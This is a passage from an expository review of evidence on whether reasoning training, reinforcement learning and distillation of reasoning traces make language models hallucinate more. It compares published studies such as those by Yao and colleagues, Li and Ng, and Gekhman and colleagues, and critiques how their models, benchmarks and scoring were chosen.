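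The base models of o1 and o3 are not known, so comparing the two cannot prove that reinforcement learning caused the rise. But a base model that knew less is not a convincing explanation for o3's higher hallucination rate, because o3 was also more accurate than o1. A new base model could have raised the rate in some other way, for instance by making it harder for later training to teach abstention, though nothing OpenAI has published suggests this.

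A base model trained on less factual text, rather than small size, could reasonably explain o4-mini's low accuracy. Which explanation is correct makes little difference overall, because o4-mini's lesser knowledge, whatever its cause, accounts for less than half of the gap between o4-mini and o1 on PersonQA.

### Changes of base in published comparisons

Researchers who want to avoid OpenAI's secrecy often study the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on the same 800,000 examples, about three quarters of them reasoning traces, and disclosed which model each one started from.

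| Distilled model | Starting model | Type of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | General base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Instruct |

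The two smallest distilled models come from a mathematics model, but their names don't show this, so it is natural to compare them with the general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) does this at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each of those comparisons changes the pretraining as well as the reasoning training. Comparing the distilled models with one another doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because DeepSeek set the initial learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, five times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

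A mathematics base model probably knows fewer general facts than a general one. Alibaba's Qwen team made Qwen2.5-Math by continuing the pretraining of general Qwen2.5 models on mathematical text. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared general Qwen2.5 models with their specialized versions on multiple-choice tests. They counted the questions that a general model got right and its specialized version got wrong, then subtracted the number that lucky guessing would produce. On four-option questions, for example, a model that scores 80% before specialization and 70% after would show about two percentage points of such reversals by chance.

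Forgetting was low to moderate overall, significantly greater in the mathematics models, and smaller in larger models. The 1.5B and 7B distilled models therefore started from the kind of model most likely to have lost facts. Some of the measured loss may not be real, because a specialized model can retain a fact but fail to give the answer in the required format. Harmon and colleagues also limited the 7B mathematics model to about 4,000 tokens of text, compared with 32,000 for the others.

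The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) compares the previous generation's mathematics and general instruct models on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. At 7B, the mathematics model scored 63.8% and the general model 68.2%, but at 1.5B the mathematics model led by 54.9% to 46.2%. These scores can't be converted into points on SimpleQA or PersonQA, so the size of the loss on those tests remains uncertain.

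One published comparison found a large increase in hallucination without a change of base model. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models pretend to have tools that they lack, such as a clock or a weather service. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did so 63% of the time, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same base, did so 96% of the time. The rate was 35% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 74% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which have different bases. The increase in the Llama pair is nearly as large, so R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's mathematics base is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase in the Qwen pair.

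Researchers can avoid the problem by starting from DeepSeek's list. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025), a study of how training changes reasoning paths, compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a third model that other developers trained from the same base using only reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues left out the 1.5B and 7B distilled models and used the other four.

### Base model or instruct model?

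Even the Llama pair is an imperfect comparison, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from Meta's base model and never went through Meta's instruct training. It therefore missed whatever that training taught about admitting a limitation, and comparing it with the instruct model measures the effect of replacing one kind of training with another. The base model is a better baseline for measuring the effect of training on the traces, but base models are hard to test. They need examples to show them what to do, and if every example contains an answer, they will tend to answer every question.

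The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a base model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and one guess in ten is right. Its developer makes an instruct model that guesses on 30 of the other 60 questions, and a reasoning model that guesses on 45 of them.

| Version | Guesses | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, prompted with examples | 60 | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| Instruct | 30 | 43 | 27 | 30 |
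| Reasoning | 45 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 15 |

The base, instruct and reasoning models all store the same facts. The reasoning model hallucinates less than the base model and more than the instruct model, so whether researchers report an improvement or a deterioration depends on which one they compare it with. Accuracy also rises against one and falls against the other. The base model is the right comparison for measuring how reasoning training changed the weights, provided that training started from it. Someone deciding whether to switch from a chatbot to a reasoning model needs the comparison with the instruct model.

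Yao and colleagues preferred to compare each reasoning model with its starting model, but they could not always do so. Running DeepSeek-V3-Base was too expensive, for instance, so they compared R1 with the instruct version of DeepSeek-V3. As a result, the type of comparator varies with the type of training. For SFT+RL models, which gained accuracy, three of the four comparators were instruct models or a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. For RL-only and SFT-only models, which mostly lost accuracy, seven of the eight were base models. (Yao and colleagues label the eighth, Llama 3.3 70B, as a base model too, but DeepSeek lists the instruct version as the starting point.) This difference could explain some of the contrast between the groups. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the one SFT+RL model compared with a base model, GLM-4-Z1-32B, also gained accuracy.

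To treat all models alike, Yao and colleagues gave the chat and reasoning models the same three examples in the prompt as the base models. DeepSeek warns that examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse. A prompt that helps bring out a base model's knowledge may therefore put a reasoning model at a disadvantage.

DeepSeek-V3 is also an imperfect stand-in for a model without reasoning training, because DeepSeek fine-tuned its instruct version partly on outputs from an early R1-series model. Both V3 and R1 may therefore show some of the effect of learning from reasoning traces.

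Comparing a reasoning model with its base model does not fully solve this, because the base model may already have been trained on worked reasoning. DeepSeek writes that the mathematics and code data for DeepSeek-V3-Base included a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers on purpose in the final phase of pretraining, but other developers now deliberately include worked reasoning in that phase. If those examples already encourage a model to work its way to an answer every time, the comparison will miss that part of the effect.

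## What do comparisons of released reasoning models find?

In May 2025, a month after OpenAI published its figures for o3, two academic groups released comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones. Yao and colleagues found that whether reasoning models hallucinated more depended on how the developer had trained them. Li and Ng found that the reasoning model hallucinated more in every pair they compared. The groups also disagree about DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which both tested, largely because they counted different things.

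### Twelve pairs on factual recall

Yao and colleagues sorted twelve reasoning models by training into four SFT+RL models, three RL-only models and five SFT-only models. They asked each model and a non-reasoning counterpart 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 17,944 TriviaQA questions. Qwen3-32B, one of the twelve, graded the responses against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the counterpart's score before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it.

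| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT+RL | Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT+RL | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT+RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL-only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
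| RL-only | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL-only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT-only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT-only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT-only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT-only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
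| SFT-only | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four SFT+RL models gained accuracy on both tests. The RL-only models lost between 5.6 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA. When Yao and colleagues averaged the two tests, all five SFT-only models lost accuracy, though the losses were mostly small. On TriviaQA, two of the five improved, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 16 points.

Yao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tends to reduce hallucination, while either one alone tends to increase it. They suggest that a long reasoning trace helps a well-trained model express its knowledge. They think fine-tuning alone teaches a model the form of reasoning but not to search its memory and try again, and that reinforcement learning alone is unstable.

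The evidence for the SFT+RL recipe is weaker than gains in all four comparisons suggest. The Qwen3-32B row compares one set of weights with itself, so it measures the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training. Yao and colleagues could not run or obtain the base models for R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B, so they used substitutes. In the remaining comparison, GLM-4-Z1-32B gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on SimpleQA. If the two SimpleQA runs are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on their difference is about 1.2 points, so the 0.6-point gain could be chance.

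The three groups differ in model size and training material as well as in the order of training stages. Two of the three RL-only models have only 7 billion parameters, and those two had by far the largest losses on TriviaQA. DeepMath-Zero's developers trained it on mathematics problems, while DeepSeek trained R1 on non-reasoning examples as well as reasoning traces. In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded helpful answers to general requests. R1 may have kept its accuracy because of this broader material, regardless of the order of the stages.

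DeepSeek's results by training stage are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning needs prior fine-tuning to preserve factual recall. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, answered 30.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the finished R1 answered 30.1%. The lowest score in the series, 17.8%, came right after fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational traces, and the next round of reinforcement learning raised it to 28.2%. R1-Zero might have kept its recall because DeepSeek-V3-Base is about 20 times larger than any base model in Yao and colleagues' RL-only group. The prompts might also explain the difference, since Yao and colleagues included three worked examples in theirs.

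### Loops, contradictions and miscalibration

Yao and colleagues studied how the errors arose by collecting wrong outputs from one model in each group and asking Qwen3-32B to check them for two faults. In flaw repetition, the model repeats the same faulty reasoning in slightly different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning before it. The figures are percentages of each model's wrong outputs.

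| Model | Training | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT+RL | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT-only | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

(Yao and colleagues introduce the third model as the 32B distilled model, but call it a 7B one in their table and in their discussion of the results. The 7B model is not among the twelve they evaluated, so "7B" is probably a misprint.)

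Yao and colleagues give an example of repetition from DeepMath-Zero. When asked what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* had said about living in fear, the model kept repeating the same invented line and never reached an answer. In their example of a mismatch, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. It tentatively settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but then answered "Fred Hager". Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so the model's reasoning and answer were both wrong as well as contradictory.

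Looping and self-contradiction are more common in the RL-only and SFT-only models, but they occur in a minority of the errors. On TriviaQA, DeepMath-Zero failed to answer 65.6% of the questions correctly, and at most 19% of those failures, or about 12% of all questions, show either fault. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, the two faults would explain only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

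Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of responses that agreed with it as the model's confidence. If a model gives the same answer eight times in ten, its confidence is 80%, and if answers with that confidence are right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across confidence levels, weighted by the number of questions at each level, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

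The calibration error fell from 0.146 for GLM-4-32B-Base to 0.120 for its reasoning version. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B was slightly more accurate on TriviaQA than its base model, so lower accuracy doesn't explain its worse calibration. Its ten responses probably agreed with one another more often without being right much more often. Asking the same question several times would then be less useful for spotting doubtful answers from the reasoning model than from its base model.

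However, calibration can deteriorate without reasoning training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruct versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and a similar test, PopQA. They measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error rose from 0.018 in the base model to 0.262 in the instruct model, and accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%. The number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 38 to 596. The other four pairs changed in the same direction, and their accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points.

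Part of the accuracy loss may reflect the format of the answers, because Huang and colleagues checked them by matching strings of text. Even so, their results are directly relevant to the RL-only and SFT-only groups, where most of the reasoning models are compared with base models. An ordinary chatbot can also look less accurate and more overconfident than its base model, so when R1-Distill-Llama-8B does, the comparison alone doesn't show that learning to reason was the cause.

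### What Yao and colleagues could not see

Yao and colleagues studied whether reasoning models are more prone to hallucination, but their tables report only accuracy, the share of correct responses, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Their grader followed SimpleQA's instructions and sorted responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so they had the figures needed to separate the two but did not publish them.

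This omission could reverse the result for R1. On SimpleQA, the share of questions without a correct answer fell from 76.2% for V3 to 71.5% for R1. Suppose V3 had a guessing rate of 0.8 and R1 a rate of 0.9. By the formula W = g × (1 − A), V3 would have hallucinated on 61% of the questions and R1 on 64%. R1 would then be both more accurate and more prone to hallucination than V3, as o3 was relative to o1. A model's accuracy can also fall while it hallucinates less, if it has begun to abstain where it used to guess.

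Some of the RL-only losses are probably not hallucinations. Yao and colleagues list DeepMath-Zero's endless loop about *House of the Dragon* as a hallucination, but it never produced an answer, and the grading instructions count a response that neither gives nor contradicts the correct answer as not attempted. The fall in MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's TriviaQA accuracy from 45.4% to 15.5% may also have causes other than hallucination. Training is unlikely to have made the model believe falsehoods about two thirds of the trivia it used to know, and broken formatting or unfinished traces would lower the score in the same way. Yao and colleagues did not analyse this model's errors.

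Yao and colleagues' evidence from inside the models is weaker still. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity at the end of the question to predict whether it will answer correctly. If a probe predicts well, the model has some internal signal of its own uncertainty. They report that the probes did worse on RL-only and SFT-only models than on their counterparts, and conclude that these models had partly lost that signal.

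The published probe scores are almost certainly a mistake. Nine of the ten match the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA to the decimal. For DeepMath-Zero, both figures are 34.4%. The probe only chooses between "right" and "wrong", so guessing at random would score 50%. The probe for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is listed at 15.5%, which means that reversing its predictions would make them right 84.5% of the time and turn it into an excellent detector of errors. The scores can't be used as evidence of whether reasoning models keep an internal record of what they don't know.

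The study's main limitation, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge, is that they trained no models themselves, because full-scale reinforcement learning was beyond their budget. They call for experiments with stricter control of the training data and the number of training steps. Their tables show that reasoning models differ widely in factual accuracy relative to their counterparts, but the claim that the training recipe causes this difference is a hypothesis.

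### Six pairs on hallucination tests

Li and Ng compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and four small instruct models with R1-distilled models of the same size. They describe each pair as a model without large-scale reinforcement learning and a model with it. But four of the six reasoning models are distilled, and DeepSeek made those by fine-tuning alone. Li and Ng justify including the distilled models by saying that they reason similarly to models trained with reinforcement learning. That may be true, but results from those four pairs are evidence about distillation rather than reinforcement learning.

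The comparison used three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. For both, a language model judged whether each answer was truthful. The third test, the question-answering part of HaluEval, has 10,000 items, each with a question and two candidate answers, and the model being tested has to pick the correct one.

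In all six pairs, the reasoning model hallucinated more on all three tests. Li and Ng chart all six pairs, and their main table has exact scores for both models in three of them. The table also has scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which they did not treat as a pair. The hallucination rate is 100 minus the score, so higher scores are better.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
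|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

OpenAI's reasoning model does better than GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's tests, so the pattern in the six pairs is not universal. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the two models share a base model, so this comparison is no better controlled than the others.

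The scores of the small distilled models are too low to take at face value. Random choice on HaluEval would score 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. To be wrong 88% of the time by choosing, a model would nearly always have to prefer the false answer. HaluEval's false answers are meant to look plausible, which might pull a weak model somewhat below 50%, but hardly that far. More likely, many of its responses were unfinished, or did not put the answer inside the tags that the prompt asked for, and the scoring counted them as hallucinations. The two small instruct models also scored below 50%, probably for similar reasons. For these pairs, the increase in "hallucination" mixes false answers with failures to follow the format, in unknown proportions. (The 7B pair also has a change of base model.)

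R1's 51.8% on HaluEval is also puzzling, because a model with its abilities should do better than chance at choosing between two answers. Li and Ng read R1's responses to a random sample of 200 items that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and sorted the errors into four categories. The most common was a mistake in the reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The next most common was correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. In another category, R1 reached the right answer but abandoned it after further reasoning. The remaining category included incomplete outputs and answers that did not match the reference.

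This check supports the view that the traces contain many of the errors. It doesn't explain why R1 did worse overall, because Li and Ng looked only at items that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. With any two models, each will get some items right that the other gets wrong. A sample of items that R1 got right and V3 got wrong would have shown how often reasoning fixes an error, and whether the faults in the first sample are specific to R1.

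Li and Ng attribute the errors to rewards that depend only on the final answer, and support this with a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning. They also trained models with a reward that included checking each reasoning step against Wikipedia. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4%, its HaluEval score from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 35.7% to 75.5%. Reinforcement learning can therefore both improve reasoning and reduce hallucination on these tests if the reward takes facts into account.

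### Why the two studies disagree about DeepSeek-R1

Yao and colleagues found R1 more accurate than V3, by 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 on TriviaQA. Li and Ng found R1 less truthful than V3, with results about 8 points worse on both TruthfulQA and HalluQA and 19 points worse on HaluEval. Both findings could be correct, since the two groups used different benchmarks.

The tasks test different abilities. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can recall a fact, and a long reasoning trace gives it several attempts. TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids repeating a familiar falsehood, and recalling a lot of related information may not help with that. In HaluEval, the prompt already contains the wrong answer, and long reasoning can lead the model to accept it.

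The most important difference may be how the benchmarks score abstention. On SimpleQA and TriviaQA, as Yao and colleagues scored them, abstaining earns nothing, so a model can raise its score by guessing. TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful, so wrong guesses lower the score. If R1 guesses more readily than V3, that alone would raise its score in one study and lower it in the other. This can't explain the HaluEval results, because both models have to choose an answer on that benchmark.

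The groups also used different judges and settings. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge and gave it the correct answer. For TruthfulQA, Li and Ng used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is truthful. GPT-3 is a much older model, so it may misjudge answers written in the style of newer models. Li and Ng ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, while Yao and colleagues used 0.6 for both V3 and R1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At a higher temperature, a trace of several thousand words has more chances to go wrong than a short answer does.

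A third paper, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), tested R1 and V3 on longer answers and got results closer to Li and Ng's. It used six benchmarks that ask for long factual responses and measured precision, the share of a response's factual claims that are correct. R1 had lower precision than V3 on all six, as did QwQ-32B compared with Qwen2.5-32B, and the average losses were in double digits. Precision fell from 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B to 38.3% for QwQ-32B, but QwQ's responses were also more detailed, so it might simply have included more facts it was less likely to get right. More detail can't explain R1's lower precision, because its answers were less detailed than V3's.

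R1 can therefore be better than V3 at giving one short fact on request but worse at writing several factually accurate paragraphs. A single "hallucination" ranking would not show this difference.

Reviews of the field have not always kept these distinctions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, cite both studies as consistently finding higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, which overlooks the gains of Yao and colleagues' entire SFT+RL group. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, set the two against each other and describe the effect of the full recipe as a matter of debate. (Zijun Yao is a co-author of that survey.)

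The most demanding review so far is by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. They asked whether anyone had shown that one specific change makes a model better at reasoning and less reliable on facts. Write ΔR for the change in reasoning ability and ΔF for the change in factual reliability. The effect is present when

ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF,

where δR and δF are the smallest changes worth counting, fixed before the test. The two models must also match in everything except the change under study.

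None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues examined met this standard, and none would have met it even without the requirements about thresholds and statistical uncertainty. They class Yao and colleagues' study as a comparison of whole training pipelines, in which data, rewards and method vary together. Their finding means that, as of August 2026, the published comparisons had not established the trade-off many people had inferred from them. It does not show that reasoning training is harmless. The standard is also stricter than some purposes need, because a change that raised hallucination without improving reasoning would fail it but still matter to anyone using the model.

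### One starting model, several kinds of training

Some experiments from 2026 avoid comparing mismatched models by training the same model in several ways. In the clearest of these, *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short factual answers. They report correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers separately. One copy of each model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, and two others by reinforcement learning. The first of these two got 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The second got 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

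The table shows results for Natural Questions items that the models had not trained on. The guessing rates are calculated from the other columns.

| Starting model | Further training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL, no penalty | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 1.00 |
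| Llama 3.1 8B | RL, errors penalized | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 30.1% | 0.0% | 69.9% | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, no penalty | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, errors penalized | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 0.06 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty eliminated abstention in both models and raised the accuracy of both by 14 points or more. But the share of wrong answers fell by about 12 points for Llama and rose by 18.5 points for Qwen. The effects on hallucination differed because Llama had rarely abstained before the training, while Qwen had abstained on almost a third of the questions. A table of accuracy scores, like Yao and colleagues', would show a clear improvement for both models.

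General statements about what a training recipe does to the hallucination rate are hard to trust. Two developers could apply identical training, measure it correctly and report opposite results because their starting models abstained at different rates. The guessing rate was more consistent here, rising to 1.00 in both models under fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning without a penalty.

The effect also appeared on TriviaQA, which none of the copies had trained on. After fine-tuning or unpenalized reinforcement learning, neither model abstained on any TriviaQA question. Unpenalized reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy from 49.7% to 64.2% and its wrong answers from 33.3% to 35.8% of questions.

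Gao and colleagues, however, trained on factual questions, and their fine-tuning examples were short answers. Developers of reasoning models train mostly on mathematics and code, and they distill long reasoning traces. The experiment shows what happens when training rewards answers to factual questions and never rewards abstaining. It does not show whether training on mathematics has the same effect on questions about people or places.

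Fine-tuning does not always eliminate abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. One version learned from traces written by DeepSeek-V3, and another from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct refusals. The version trained on traces was the best at refusing unanswerable questions, but it did clearly worse on answerable ones and refused them more often than any other trained version. Its training data included many refusals, whereas Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which always answered, had seen only answers.

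Training on examples of abstention doesn't guarantee that outcome either. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) fine-tuned models on questions about when things happened, some of them unanswerable, and included training to abstain. The models still answered too many of the unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on the easier question set, but on the harder set it made the model avoid abstaining and try to answer far more of the unanswerable questions. The paper's explanation is that recognizing a hard question as unanswerable takes more skill than guessing an answer.

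## What does training on a teacher's reasoning traces do?

Distilled models help test whether a model needs reinforcement learning of its own to start hallucinating more. In the comparisons of released models, Yao and colleagues' SFT-only group lost accuracy on average, but those results could not show what in the traces caused the loss.

### How distillation works

The developer first collects questions with known answers. These are typically mathematics or coding problems, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. The teacher writes a trace and an answer for each question, and the developer discards the traces whose answers don't match the known ones. Another model often tidies the remaining traces into a consistent format, according to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025).

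The student then learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in the trace from the question and everything the teacher wrote before that token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more probable. DeepSeek went through its 800,000 examples two or three times.

A student trained on a teacher's reasoning traces carries the teacher's habits over to new questions. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, studied distilled models' answers to new mathematics and science questions. They compared the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student gave each sentence. On average, more than 70% of the sentences were of two kinds. The first kind was much more typical of the teacher than of the original student. The second was about equally typical of both but became more probable with training,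 so distillation also strengthens some of the student's own habits. In the smaller models, sentences of the second kind were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

Distillation could cause hallucination in two ways. First, the student could learn to assert facts it doesn't know. Suppose a question asks how old Ilse Marten, an invented composer, was when her first opera opened. The teacher writes in its trace that she was born in 1871 and the opera opened in 1902, so she was 31. The teacher learned both dates in pretraining, but the smaller student learned neither. Without training on the trace, the student would give about 1% probability to each of many plausible birth years, and some probability to a phrase such as "I'm not sure when she was born".

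Training makes the student more likely to write "1871" at that point and less likely to admit doubt. The student can learn this by memorizing Marten's birth year, which usually takes many repetitions. It can also partly learn it by becoming more likely to write a plausible year for any name and continue. When someone later asks about a different composer, the student may invent a birth year and then subtract it correctly. Checking the teacher's answers doesn't prevent this, because the teacher's answer was correct.

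The other possibility is that the student copies a way of answering. The developer's check removes any trace that ends in "I don't know", because that never matches the known solution. Every trace left in the training set therefore ends in a definite answer, even if the teacher often abstained. The student could learn from this to always end its reasoning with an answer, even if it already knew every fact in the traces.

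An experimenter can tell the two effects apart by changing the training set. Removing facts that the student doesn't know should stop the first and leave the second. Adding traces that end in a justified abstention should weaken the second.

### Training on facts the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others had suggested that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions.

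The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the effect in a formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

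K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Some of the loss came from facts the model had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

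In another experiment, half of the training facts were unknown to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". They reported accuracy only on attempted questions, so the table shows their figures converted into shares of all questions.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
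| The true answer | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% | 1.00 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 0.35 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% | 0.32 |

At the early stopping point, changing the label removed more than half of the wrong answers but also lowered correct answers by about 7 points. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found a similar pattern. A model's answer to an unfamiliar question tends to resemble the responses that its training data paired with unfamiliar examples. The model produces specific facts if those responses did, and abstains if they admitted ignorance.

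DeepSeek's two or three passes may still be enough to cause the damage that Gekhman and colleagues saw, because the number of passes at which harm begins depends on the model, the data and the learning rate. When Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy started to fall after one or two passes.

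Kaplan and colleagues trained models on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other facts they had known well before training. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy ended at 96%. The new facts therefore caused the drop, and fine-tuning on questions and answers was harmless here by itself.

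They reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself and involves no reasoning teacher. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

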